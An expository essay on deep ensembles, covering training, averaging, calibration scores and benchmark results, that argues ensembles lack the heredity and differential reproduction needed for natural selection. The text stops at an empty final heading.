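# Deep ensembles as populations without differential reproduction

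## What a deep ensemble is, and what natural selection would need

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that engineers train separately on the same task. For any input, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of its members' predictions. Engineers use ensembles mainly to estimate uncertainty better. A single network often assigns too high a probability to a wrong answer. An average of several tends to do so less, and wide disagreement among the members is a rough warning that an input is unfamiliar. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method for this purpose in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. In their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still treat it as the standard for judging newer methods.

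An ensemble is also a population, at least in the loose sense of a collection of variants of one kind of thing, some better than others. But natural selection doesn't act on it, because nobody copies the members that do well or replaces the ones that do badly.

### Weights, loss, gradient, seed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It can take in a photograph, for example, as a list of pixel values. In each layer, the network multiplies and adds values according to its weights, then applies a nonlinear function to the results. The output is a set of probabilities, such as 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". These probabilities are useless at nearly all settings of the weights, and only a few settings make the network a good cat detector.

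Training is the search for a good setting. It needs examples with known answers, and a *loss*: a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit those answers. Calculus then supplies the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program moves every weight a small step the other way,

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. Then it takes a fresh handful of examples and does the same again, many thousands of times.

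The program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. It uses a random-number generator for both, and the *random seed* is the number that initializes the generator. The same program with the same data and the same seed produces the same network, apart from differences caused by hardware. A new seed leads to different final weights because the loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial weights. Two networks trained with different seeds can score about equally well overall and still disagree about a particular photograph.

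### The equal-weight average

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues uses exactly this accident of the starting point. Take M networks of the same design, give each its own random start and its own shuffling, train each on the entire dataset, and average:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y|x).

Here p_m(y|x) is the probability that member m assigns to answer y for input x, and the sum runs over all M members. The ensemble averages its members' predictions, not their weights.

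The original recipe used M = 5 networks by default. Gillis and Trappenberg report that this size is still common and that larger ensembles bring diminishing returns. Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the resources needed for one, which can rule out the method for very large models. The original recipe also included extra training on slightly distorted inputs, which its pseudocode marked as optional.

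An older way to make members differ is to train each one on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made performance worse, and that random initialization and shuffling of the data were enough.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a deep ensemble to tell real astronomical events from instrument artefacts. It trains networks of one architecture separately on the same dataset, starting from different random weights, and averages their probabilities. It uses the standard deviation of those probabilities to measure uncertainty. In an invented example, five members put the probability of a real event at 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, so the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.2.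 If all five put it at 0.8, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero. The higher standard deviation in the first case shows that the members disagree, and it might be worth examining why one gave a much lower probability than the rest.

### How to score a probability

One dry day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 70% chance of rain, so judging stated probabilities takes many forecasts. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8. If the network is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct.

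*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns this into a number. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the fraction correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by how many predictions it holds:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

If only 60 of the 100 predictions at 0.8 had been correct, that bin's gap would be 0.2. A known weakness of the measure is that its value changes with the choice of bins. Useless predictions can also score well on it. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

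Two other scores penalise that forecast. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true answer, averaged over cases. A probability of 0.8 scores about 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. Lower is better, and the penalty for confident error has no upper limit. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and the outcomes, counting the true answer as 1 and the others as 0. With two possible answers, the same two cases score 0.04 and 0.98, so a single confident error affects the Brier score far less than the NLL.

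Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. NLL is also the usual training loss for classification networks, so a member's loss is a readily available measure of how well it does. Anyone who wanted to breed from the best members would probably use it to choose them.

### Why anyone would bring in natural selection

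Some arguments about AI risk reason from evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will vary, that companies and armies will keep and imitate those that compete best, and that the traits that spread as a result will tend to be selfish, whatever the designers wanted. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) is a more mathematical example, which models an AI population whose types differ in how aligned they are. In one simulation, six types start equally abundant, and the type with the best long-run growth comes to dominate over 200 AI generations. Apart from random fluctuation, the logarithm of the ratio of any two types' abundances changes at a steady rate equal to the difference in their expected log growth rates.

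An equal-weight ensemble also starts with several variants with equal shares, but those shares never change. If the conclusions about selfish traits depend on changing shares, they do not apply to ensembles, however much an ensemble looks like a population. (Whether the evolutionary arguments are right where shares do change is a separate dispute.) Ensembles are a slightly awkward example for Hendrycks, who uses them as part of his case that AI populations will vary and calls it an iron law that an ensemble is more accurate than a single system. That is too strong, since an ensemble of four bad networks and one good one can be less accurate than the good one alone. Even if the law held, the benefit of variation would come from averaging, with no selection involved.

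Comparing an ensemble to a population often gets mixed up with comparing gradient training to natural selection. The first comparison concerns what happens between networks, and the second concerns what happens inside one network during training. In the forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) objected to the second, arguing that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is only a learning rule, which engineers choose along with the architecture and starting state.

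### Lewontin's conditions

The usual test for whether a population evolves by natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which gives three principles: individuals differ in their traits; different traits bring different rates of survival and reproduction; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to later generations are correlated. Lewontin deliberately stated these principles without mentioning genes or even living things.

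The third principle needs a small repair. As Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out, it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall parents have more children than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's number of children after that. Lewontin's own later wording fits this better, and it gives the version to use here:

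1. *Variation*: members of the population differ.
2. *Heredity*: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. *Differential reproduction*: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

An ensemble meets the first condition, since its members make different predictions on the same inputs. How different they are is an empirical matter.

A deep ensemble fails the second condition. Each member starts from random numbers and gets everything else from the data, with no information from any other member. The members can train in parallel on machines that exchange no data, unlike in *boosting*, an older family of ensemble methods in which engineers fit members one after another, using the results of earlier members to fit later ones. Members of a deep ensemble do resemble one another, because they have the same architecture and saw the same examples.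 But one of the formulations that Godfrey-Smith collects, from the biologist John Endler, explicitly excludes this kind of resemblance, because it requires the link between parent and offspring to be at least partly independent of a common environment.

The third condition also fails, because no member leaves any offspring. Even if one member has half the loss of another, each still has a weight of 1/M in the average.

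Lewontin discusses a very similar chemical case. On the view of life's origin current in 1970, the first complex organic molecules formed by reactions in which existing molecules supplied no information to new ones. The molecules varied, and presumably some were more stable than others, but without a template there was no heredity "and so no possibility of natural selection". He contrasts this with a test-tube experiment by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, in which an enzyme copied RNA from a template and sometimes made mistakes. In the presence of an inhibiting chemical, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one molecule of each would grow in 41 minutes to about a thousand ordinary molecules and about one and a half million mutants.

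### Could a looser definition let ensembles in?

Philosophers of biology disagree about which conditions are necessary for natural selection, so the conclusion about ensembles may depend on how strictly we read those conditions.

Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which nobody reproduces and individuals of one type die faster than those of another, so the proportions of the types change. He calls this *culling* and mostly agrees with those who deny that it is natural selection by itself, though he admits a grey area. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, describe a common compromise, in which survival differences alone can produce a weak form of natural selection, but the form that builds something like an eye needs more. An engineer who trains ten networks and throws away the worst five is culling. The standard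 deep ensemble lacks even this weak form of selection, because every member that enters the average stays in it.

*Populations without Reproduction* (Charbonneau, 2014) takes a more radical position, arguing that lines of descent from parent to offspring are not necessary. A population needs some process that renews its parts, and some way for changes in its make-up to persist from one generation to the next. This would let in some strange cases, but a deep ensemble still fails because it has a single generation and its make-up never changes.

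Hendrycks loosens the heredity requirement in a different way. He replaces it with "retention", which requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones. He argues that retention occurs even when developers train an AI from scratch, because they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked. This seems right to me as a description of the AI industry, and a deep ensemble recipe can spread that way too. But the members of one ensemble all share the recipe that developers pass on, and nobody passes on the differences that come from their random starts, so retention has no variation to preserve.

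Something like selection does occur within each member of an ensemble. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes a wider category of which natural selection is one case, and lists neural networks among its examples. *Cumulative selection* requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. It can happen in a population of one. Arthur's model is a combination lock with 23 letter wheels and a target phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take some 10^25 years to hit the phrase, while spinning only the wheels that are still wrong takes minutes. A network in training also builds on its own earlier state, although the gradient directs its steps toward lower loss, whereas the lock's wheels spin at random. On this view, an ensemble of five networks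 is like five separate locks, and progress on one doesn't help the others.

### Four arrangements

Engineers can do other things with a set of networks than average them equally, and four arrangements need separate names.

*Equal averaging* is the deep ensemble. Each member's share is 1/M, whatever its score.

*Reweighting* gives better-performing members a larger share of the average without copying or deleting any of them. The prediction becomes Σ w_m p_m(y|x), where the shares w_m add up to one. The best-known example is Bayesian model averaging, in which a model's share is its probability given the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it as a soft way of selecting the single best model, and contrast it with an ensemble, which combines models. The shares can even follow the replicator equation, the standard rule for how the proportions of different types change under selection.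 But the networks themselves don't change, and a member whose share has dropped to nearly nothing stays in the ensemble, where a change of weighting can raise its share again.

*Copying* means overwriting one member's weights with those of a better-scoring member during training. Suppose that in an ensemble of five the best member overwrites the worst. The average now counts the best one twice, so at that moment the predictions are the same as if reweighting had raised its share from 1/5 to 2/5 and cut the worst one's to zero. Unlike reweighting, however, copying eliminates the worst member. There is now a parent and an offspring, and a variant's share has grown because of how it performed, which satisfies all three of Lewontin's conditions. On its own, copying can spread the best network in the initial set but cannot produce a better one. Repeated often enough, it leaves M identical networks,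 whose average is no different from any one of them.

With *copying followed by further change*, the copy continues training, perhaps with altered settings, and drifts away from its original. The next round then selects among variants that did not exist in the first. Arthur's model has a version of this, with many sequences in place of one lock. It copies the current best sequence N times, alters the copies at random, keeps whichever now has the most letters right, and repeats. Spiegelman's RNA went through the same process, with an enzyme's mistakes supplying the changes. Of the four arrangements, this is the only one in which improvements found by one member can become the starting point for the others.

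## The first deep ensemble experiments and the gain in calibration

Equal averaging involves no selection among the members, so selection cannot explain the ensemble's gains. By Jensen's inequality, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is never worse than the average NLL of its members. Calibration is not guaranteed to improve, but it usually does because single networks tend to be overconfident and averaging lowers confidence.

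### The recipe step by step

The 2016 recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues starts with the training loss, which should be a proper scoring rule. For classification this changes nothing, because NLL is already the usual loss. It matters when a network predicts a quantity, such as the year in which a song came out. Engineers usually train such a network to minimise squared error, and its output is a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. In the recipe, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the NLL of a bell curve with that mean and variance:

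½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ² + constant.

A larger variance shrinks the second term when the prediction is far from the true value y, but it raises the first term. The loss is therefore lowest when the variance matches the network's typical squared error.

The spread of predictions from five ordinary networks trained on squared error is, on its own, a poor measure of uncertainty, because the predictions can be close together and still wrong. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this spread as the variance on the song data, intervals that should have contained 80% of the true years contained only 20%. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the same method gave an NLL of 17.28, against 2.55 for a single network with a variance output and 2.41 for five such networks.

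The next step, *adversarial training*, is optional. For each training example x, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. It then moves every pixel a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The default ε is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The network trains on both x and x′ with the same label, which makes its probabilities change less between nearly identical images. This training helped at every ensemble size on MNIST's handwritten digits. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it helped slightly with one network and less as the ensemble grew. It made no significant difference on the regression tasks.

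The last step is to train each member on all the data. An older practice, common with decision trees, was to train each member on a random resample, which is called *bagging*. Bagging suits methods that always produce the same model from the same data, because resampling supplies the variation that averaging needs. Neural networks already vary because of their random starts. Resampling removes more than a third of the distinct examples from each network's training data, which makes each network worse. Averaging can't make up for that, because it cancels errors that differ between members but leaves the ones they share.

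### Results on ImageNet and on unseen classes

The largest test in the 2016 paper used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and up to ten networks of a design called Inception. The share of photographs whose most probable label was wrong fell from 22.17% with one network to 19.10% with five and 18.68% with ten. NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities on the correct labels rose from 0.38 with one network to 0.45 with ten. Adding a second network lowered NLL to 0.867, which was more than half of the improvement achieved with ten.

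Those networks are long out of date, but later work has also found diminishing returns. The figures are weaker evidence about calibration than they look. NLL falls when a network becomes better calibrated or gets more answers right, and the ImageNet results include no separate measure of calibration.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested inputs for which no available answer was correct, by training networks on handwritten digits and then giving them images of letters. Given a letter, a network should spread the probability over all ten digits. *Entropy*, −Σ p log p, measures this spread. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers have equal shares. The ensemble's entropy on letters rose as members were added, and it rose much faster than that of *Monte Carlo dropout*, a method that needs less computation. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several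 times, switches off a random part of it each time, and averages the outputs. It still labeled some letters as digits with near certainty.

The same contrast appeared when networks trained on house numbers received small photographs of objects from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In a third test, the networks trained only on ImageNet's dog images, and their uncertainty estimates for other categories improved as the ensemble grew.

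In the letter test, the members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. They had all learned from the same images of 1s, so presumably they all gave it the same wrong label. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that all members make together. Averaging their predictions does not reduce it, and it cannot be detected by looking for disagreement among them.

### Why the average can't score worse than the mean member

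The curve of −log p is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points: for a convex function, the function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values. If p_m is the probability that member m gives to the true label, then

−log( (1/M) Σ p_m ) ≤ (1/M) Σ ( −log p_m ).

The left side is the ensemble's NLL and the right side is the mean NLL of its members. Suppose three members give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their NLLs are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.607. The ensemble's average probability is 0.6, which gives an NLL of 0.511. The third member's low probability gives it a high NLL on its own, but adds much less to the ensemble's NLL because the other members raise the average probability.

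The inequality holds on every example and for any set of networks, but it compares the ensemble only with its average member. The best member in this example scores 0.105, far better than the ensemble.

Over many examples, however, an ensemble can beat all its members. Suppose one member gives the true labels of two photographs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Each has a mean NLL of 0.655. Their average is 0.6 on both photographs, which gives a mean NLL of 0.511. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, report that ensembles of 100 networks did better than all their individual members at forecasting El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. The improvement levelled off at about 10 to 20 members.

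In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) show that averaging improves the Brier score by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities. If there are two possible answers, the three members above have Brier scores of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. Their averaged prediction scores 0.16, which is 0.06 lower. The variance of their probabilities, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, is also 0.06. The members' disagreement about an input therefore measures how much averaging helps on that input, and engineers can compute it without knowing the true answer.

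### A better score without better calibration

On any input, an ensemble's confidence, meaning the probability of its most probable answer, can't exceed the mean confidence of its members. The two are equal if all members favour the same answer. Otherwise the ensemble's confidence is usually lower, and its accuracy is typically higher than that of its members. Overconfidence is an excess of confidence over accuracy, so averaging tends to reduce it. But no similar inequality holds for calibration, and if the members are already well calibrated, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident.

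A small invented example shows both effects. Suppose a set of photographs shows cats and dogs equally often, and two networks use different clues, such as ears and tails. Each assigns a probability of 0.8 to the animal its clue indicates and is right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated. Their mistakes are independent and equally likely for both animals.

The two networks are both right on 64% of the photographs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, their average probability for the animal they chose is still 0.8, but they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.5 for each animal, which is the correct probability. The ensemble's ECE is about 0.10, although each member's is zero, but its NLL is better, at 0.429 against 0.500 for each member.

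The ensemble's 0.8 should have been 0.94, and engineers can often correct this kind of error after training. *Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues recommended for single networks, divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before they become probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on data held out from training. In the example, they can divide the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by T. Setting T to 0.5 changes 0.8 to 0.94, leaves 0.5 unchanged, and lowers NLL to 0.374.

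The example also suggests that engineers should calibrate the ensemble rather than its members. Wu and Gales showed in 2021 that an ensemble of separately calibrated networks can be underconfident. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared the two approaches using ensembles of four or eight networks on images, molecules, forest data and news articles. On CIFAR-10, giving each member its own temperature improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A single temperature chosen for the whole ensemble improved its calibration on three of the four tasks, often modestly, but could worsen it on the molecules.

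Fredsgaard and Schmidt found a similar conflict in deciding when to stop training. Engineers often stop training a network when its loss on held-out data no longer improves, because the network then starts to fit accidents of the training set. They compared stopping each member at its own best point with stopping all members when the ensemble's loss stopped improving. The second rule made training longer and generally left the individual members with worse NLL and calibration, but the ensemble had lower error and NLL on all four tasks.

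*Weight decay*, a penalty that keeps weights small, showed a weaker version of the same effect. On three tasks, ensembles did best with a lighter penalty than single networks did. The benefit was small and not uniform. On the forest data, the lighter penalty cut the ensemble's error from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised its ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

Ensembling helped most when the members were trained without weight decay. On the news articles, the average member then had an NLL of 1.085 and an ECE of 0.103, while the ensemble had an NLL of 0.328 and an ECE of 0.029. Averaging the members' predictions corrected most of their severe overconfidence.

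Tuning the ensemble as a whole requires holding out data that no member has trained on. Holding out too much left every network with too few training examples, and holding out 1–5% usually worked best for temperature scaling.

These results matter for any scheme that copies the members with the lowest loss, because a network's own loss does not reliably predict how much it improves an ensemble. In the early-stopping experiment, the networks that made the better ensembles would have looked worse individually.

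### What happens when the data change

Good calibration on familiar data is of limited use if it disappears when a camera lens gets dirty. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether calibration survives such changes by distorting the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. Their ensembles had ten members. The table gives ECE across the 80 distorted versions of each test set.

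| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased, but the ensembles remained the most reliable under strong distortion. Temperature scaling did well on clean and slightly distorted images but fell behind on more distorted ones, because it applies the same temperature to every input, and a temperature that suits clean photographs is too low for blurred ones.

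Increasing the ensemble to as many as 50 members continued to help on CIFAR-10, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit.

The ensembles were not best on every test. On handwritten digits, an approximate Bayesian method was much better under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues also tested click prediction on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, simulating change by replacing some of the category labels at random. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the single network's 0.097, but its median NLL was better, at 0.552 against 0.788, so it scored better without being better calibrated.

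In a test with DNA sequences, the networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and then received a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. The ensemble did better than the other methods but was still overconfident, as fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

McAfee and Barnes studied a slower shift, climate change, by training one ensemble on simulated climate from 1850 to 1949 and testing it on simulations that ran to 2098. As the simulated ocean warmed, errors and disagreement between members both grew. The ensemble's advantage over its average member grew too, as it must under the Brier score, where this advantage equals the disagreement. The uncertainty in each network's own forecast was a less reliable sign of error than the disagreement.

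### Can one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by training single networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in an image network. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, which suggested that size did not explain the advantage.

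Abe and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network (WideResNet-18-4) that performed equally well. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. Across images, their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set, about the correlation expected between two ensembles of equal quality.

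Abe and colleagues also tested the usual explanation for an ensemble's behaviour on unfamiliar data, which is that the members disagree more there. The members did disagree more, but they were also individually less confident. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar data. So on these image tests, disagreement added little to the members' own probabilities as a sign that data was unfamiliar.

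Finally, they tested whether ensembles do better on shifted data than their performance on ordinary data would predict. Earlier work had shown that a single network's accuracy on a shifted test set closely tracks its accuracy on the original one. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when their members had different architectures. Their advantage on shifted data therefore comes mainly from better performance overall.

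The two teams' results are hard to reconcile completely. Abe and colleagues' argument applies only to networks that match a ten-member ensemble on ordinary data, and doubling a network's filters does not guarantee that it will. Abe and colleagues also focused more on newly collected photographs than on artificial distortions.

Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They accept that ensembles improve on their members, and they call ensembling a dependable way to get that improvement, since a single network that performs as well is not always easy to find. But they deny that the improvement requires several networks. If they are right, the calibration gain is weak evidence that populations of networks have special abilities, because a single network can have the same gain.

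### Cheaper ensembles and their members' disagreement

The cost of several full networks has led engineers to look for ensembles that share most of their weights. In *BatchEnsemble*, all members use one matrix of weights W in each layer, and each member i has two short lists of its own numbers, r_i and s_i. The member's weight in row a and column b is

W_i[a,b] = W[a,b] · r_i[a] · s_i[b].

For a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, four separate members need 4,000,000 weights and a BatchEnsemble of four needs 1,008,000. This saving limits the differences between members to the scaling of whole rows and whole columns.

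Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble of four members, using ResNet-18 networks. They tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-10-C, a distorted version, at its strongest distortion setting.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C NLL | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
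|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.308 |

BatchEnsemble performed almost exactly like a single network. The deep ensemble was clearly better, though its ECE of 0.206 on the distorted images is still poor. BatchEnsemble probably did worse because its members disagreed so little that averaging their predictions gained almost nothing from Jensen's inequality. Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions, which is zero when all members give identical probabilities. On the distorted images, it was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the deep ensemble.

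BatchEnsemble saved memory, with 11.22 million weights compared with 44.71 million for the deep ensemble, but it saved little training time. Zamyatin and colleagues had every member process every example, so training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

The result may depend on how the members start. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the numbers in r_i and s_i from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the members began as fairly similar rescalings of one another. A few months earlier, Fredsgaard and Schmidt had also got poor results from this starting rule on CIFAR-10, using a different network. When they instead set each number to +1 or −1 at random, BatchEnsemble's NLL improved from 0.363 to 0.258 and its ECE from 0.041 to 0.020. Their deep ensemble had an NLL of 0.221 and an ECE of 0.014. Zamyatin and colleagues attributed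 their disagreement with the original BatchEnsemble paper's favourable results mostly to their smaller networks and shorter training. The starting rule is another possible cause, and repeating their experiment with random signs would test it.

Disagreement alone is also not enough for a good score. On the same entropy measure, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found more disagreement in BatchEnsemble with random signs (0.106) than in the deep ensemble (0.086), but BatchEnsemble still scored worse. Disagreement affects how much averaging improves on the mean member, but the mean member may not be very good.

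## How different independently trained members are

An ensemble beats its average member only when the members make different predictions, and in a deep ensemble those differences come from the random seeds. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks trained from separate starts differ far more in their predictions than networks taken from a single training run.

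Their explanation is that separate starts lead to different modes. A *mode* is a region of weight space around one good solution, where networks make similar predictions. A single run enters one mode and tends to stay there, even if its weights keep changing a lot.

### Comparing weights and comparing predictions

To compare the weights of two networks, Fort and colleagues treated each set as one long list of numbers and computed the *cosine similarity*,

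cos(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁·θ₂ / (|θ₁| |θ₂|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On its own, this number reveals little about behaviour. Two long lists of random numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular. Renumbering a network's hidden units, and moving their connections with them, also changes the list without changing any output.

They also measured the share of test inputs that a network labels differently from a reference network. They divided this share by the network's error rate, 1 − a, where a is its accuracy, because less accurate networks disagree more often just because they make more mistakes.

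Suppose that two networks each label 90% of images correctly, with ten possible labels. If their mistakes were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 18% of images, and both would be wrong in different ways on another 0.9%. They would disagree on 18.9% of images, which, divided by the 10% error rate, gives a score of 1.89. At the other extreme, randomly changing 11.25% of the labels in a copy of one network's answers lowers the copy's accuracy to 80% and gives a score of only 0.1125/0.2, or 0.56. A network with 80% accuracy and independent mistakes would score 1.39. Random corruption therefore produces little disagreement relative to the accuracy lost.

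Fort and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some comparisons on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from the same run had similar weights and predictions. Networks trained from separate starts had almost perpendicular final weights, and their predictions differed much more, although the networks were about equally accurate.

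Networks can have similar accuracy but make different predictions, even when a continuous path of low loss connects them. On a straight line between two separately trained networks in weight space, the loss is high in the middle, but it stays low along some curved paths. When Fort and colleagues followed such a path, accuracy stayed fairly constant while the predictions changed substantially. A selection rule based only on accuracy would rate all the networks on the path about equally.

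They also separated the effects of the initial weights and the order of the data. Both added to the diversity, but the initial weights contributed more. Data order had a larger effect when the training steps were larger.

### Can a single mode supply enough variety?

Getting several different networks from a single training run would take less computation than training each one separately. Fort and colleagues tried four ways of making new networks from a finished one. They moved its weights in random directions, switched off random parts of it (Monte Carlo dropout), and drew new weights from each of two Gaussian distributions fitted to the last stages of training. At a given accuracy, the new networks disagreed less with the original than separately trained networks did. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

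The contrast was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities of five networks lay from their average. The divergence is zero when all predictions are identical. It was 0.384 for separate starts, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for networks from one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two bell-curve methods.

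A finished network may be too late a starting point for building an ensemble within one mode. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) built better single-mode ensembles by starting earlier in training. They relied on a previous finding that the mode a run will end in is settled quite early, sometimes after only a few passes through the data. If engineers copy the network at that point and continue training each copy with the data in a different order, all the copies end in the same mode.

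Lion and colleagues checked this by averaging the networks' weights instead of their predictions. Averaging the branches' weights produced networks about as accurate as the branches. But averaging the weights of separately trained networks lowered accuracy by 54 to 72 percentage points, depending on the dataset, because the average lay in the high-loss region between modes.

The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of five small ResNet20 networks. The deep ensemble, the checkpoints and the branches without distillation had the same total training budget. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

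| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of the deep ensemble | 93.01% | 73.44% | 55.36% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.43% | 78.15% | 62.85% |
| Checkpoints from one run | 94.00% | 74.95% | 58.36% |
| Branches from one early checkpoint | 94.17% | 75.92% | 59.83% |
| Branches with distillation | 94.46% | 77.56% | 62.61% |

*Distillation* means training one network to reproduce another's probabilities as well as the correct labels. Lion and colleagues used it to train each branch to imitate a different member of a deep ensemble they had already trained. The method saves no computation, and they used it only to test whether a good ensemble could exist within one mode. They concluded that it could, at least for ResNets. A larger gap remained with vision transformers (42.31% against 44.05% on Tiny ImageNet).

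The accuracies are weaker evidence about diversity. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the branches' average accuracy from 73.53% to 75.33%. Averaging the branches then added 2.2 points, slightly less than the 2.4 points it added without distillation and much less than the 4.7 in the deep ensemble. The other two datasets show the same pattern. The distilled branches caught up because each was more accurate, not because averaging them helped more.

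Lion and colleagues argued that distillation is not just a general aid to training, because it barely improved a deep ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 78.15% to 78.42%. But it raised the accuracy of that ensemble's individual members by 1.8 points, as much as it raised the branches' accuracy. So a single mode can contain an accurate ensemble, but separately trained networks still seem to gain more from averaging.

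Branching copies a network regardless of how well it scored, so no selection takes place. The results suggest that if better-scoring members were copied late in training, averaging a copy with its parent would probably help less than averaging two networks from separate starts, because the copy starts in its parent's mode.

### The squared-error identity

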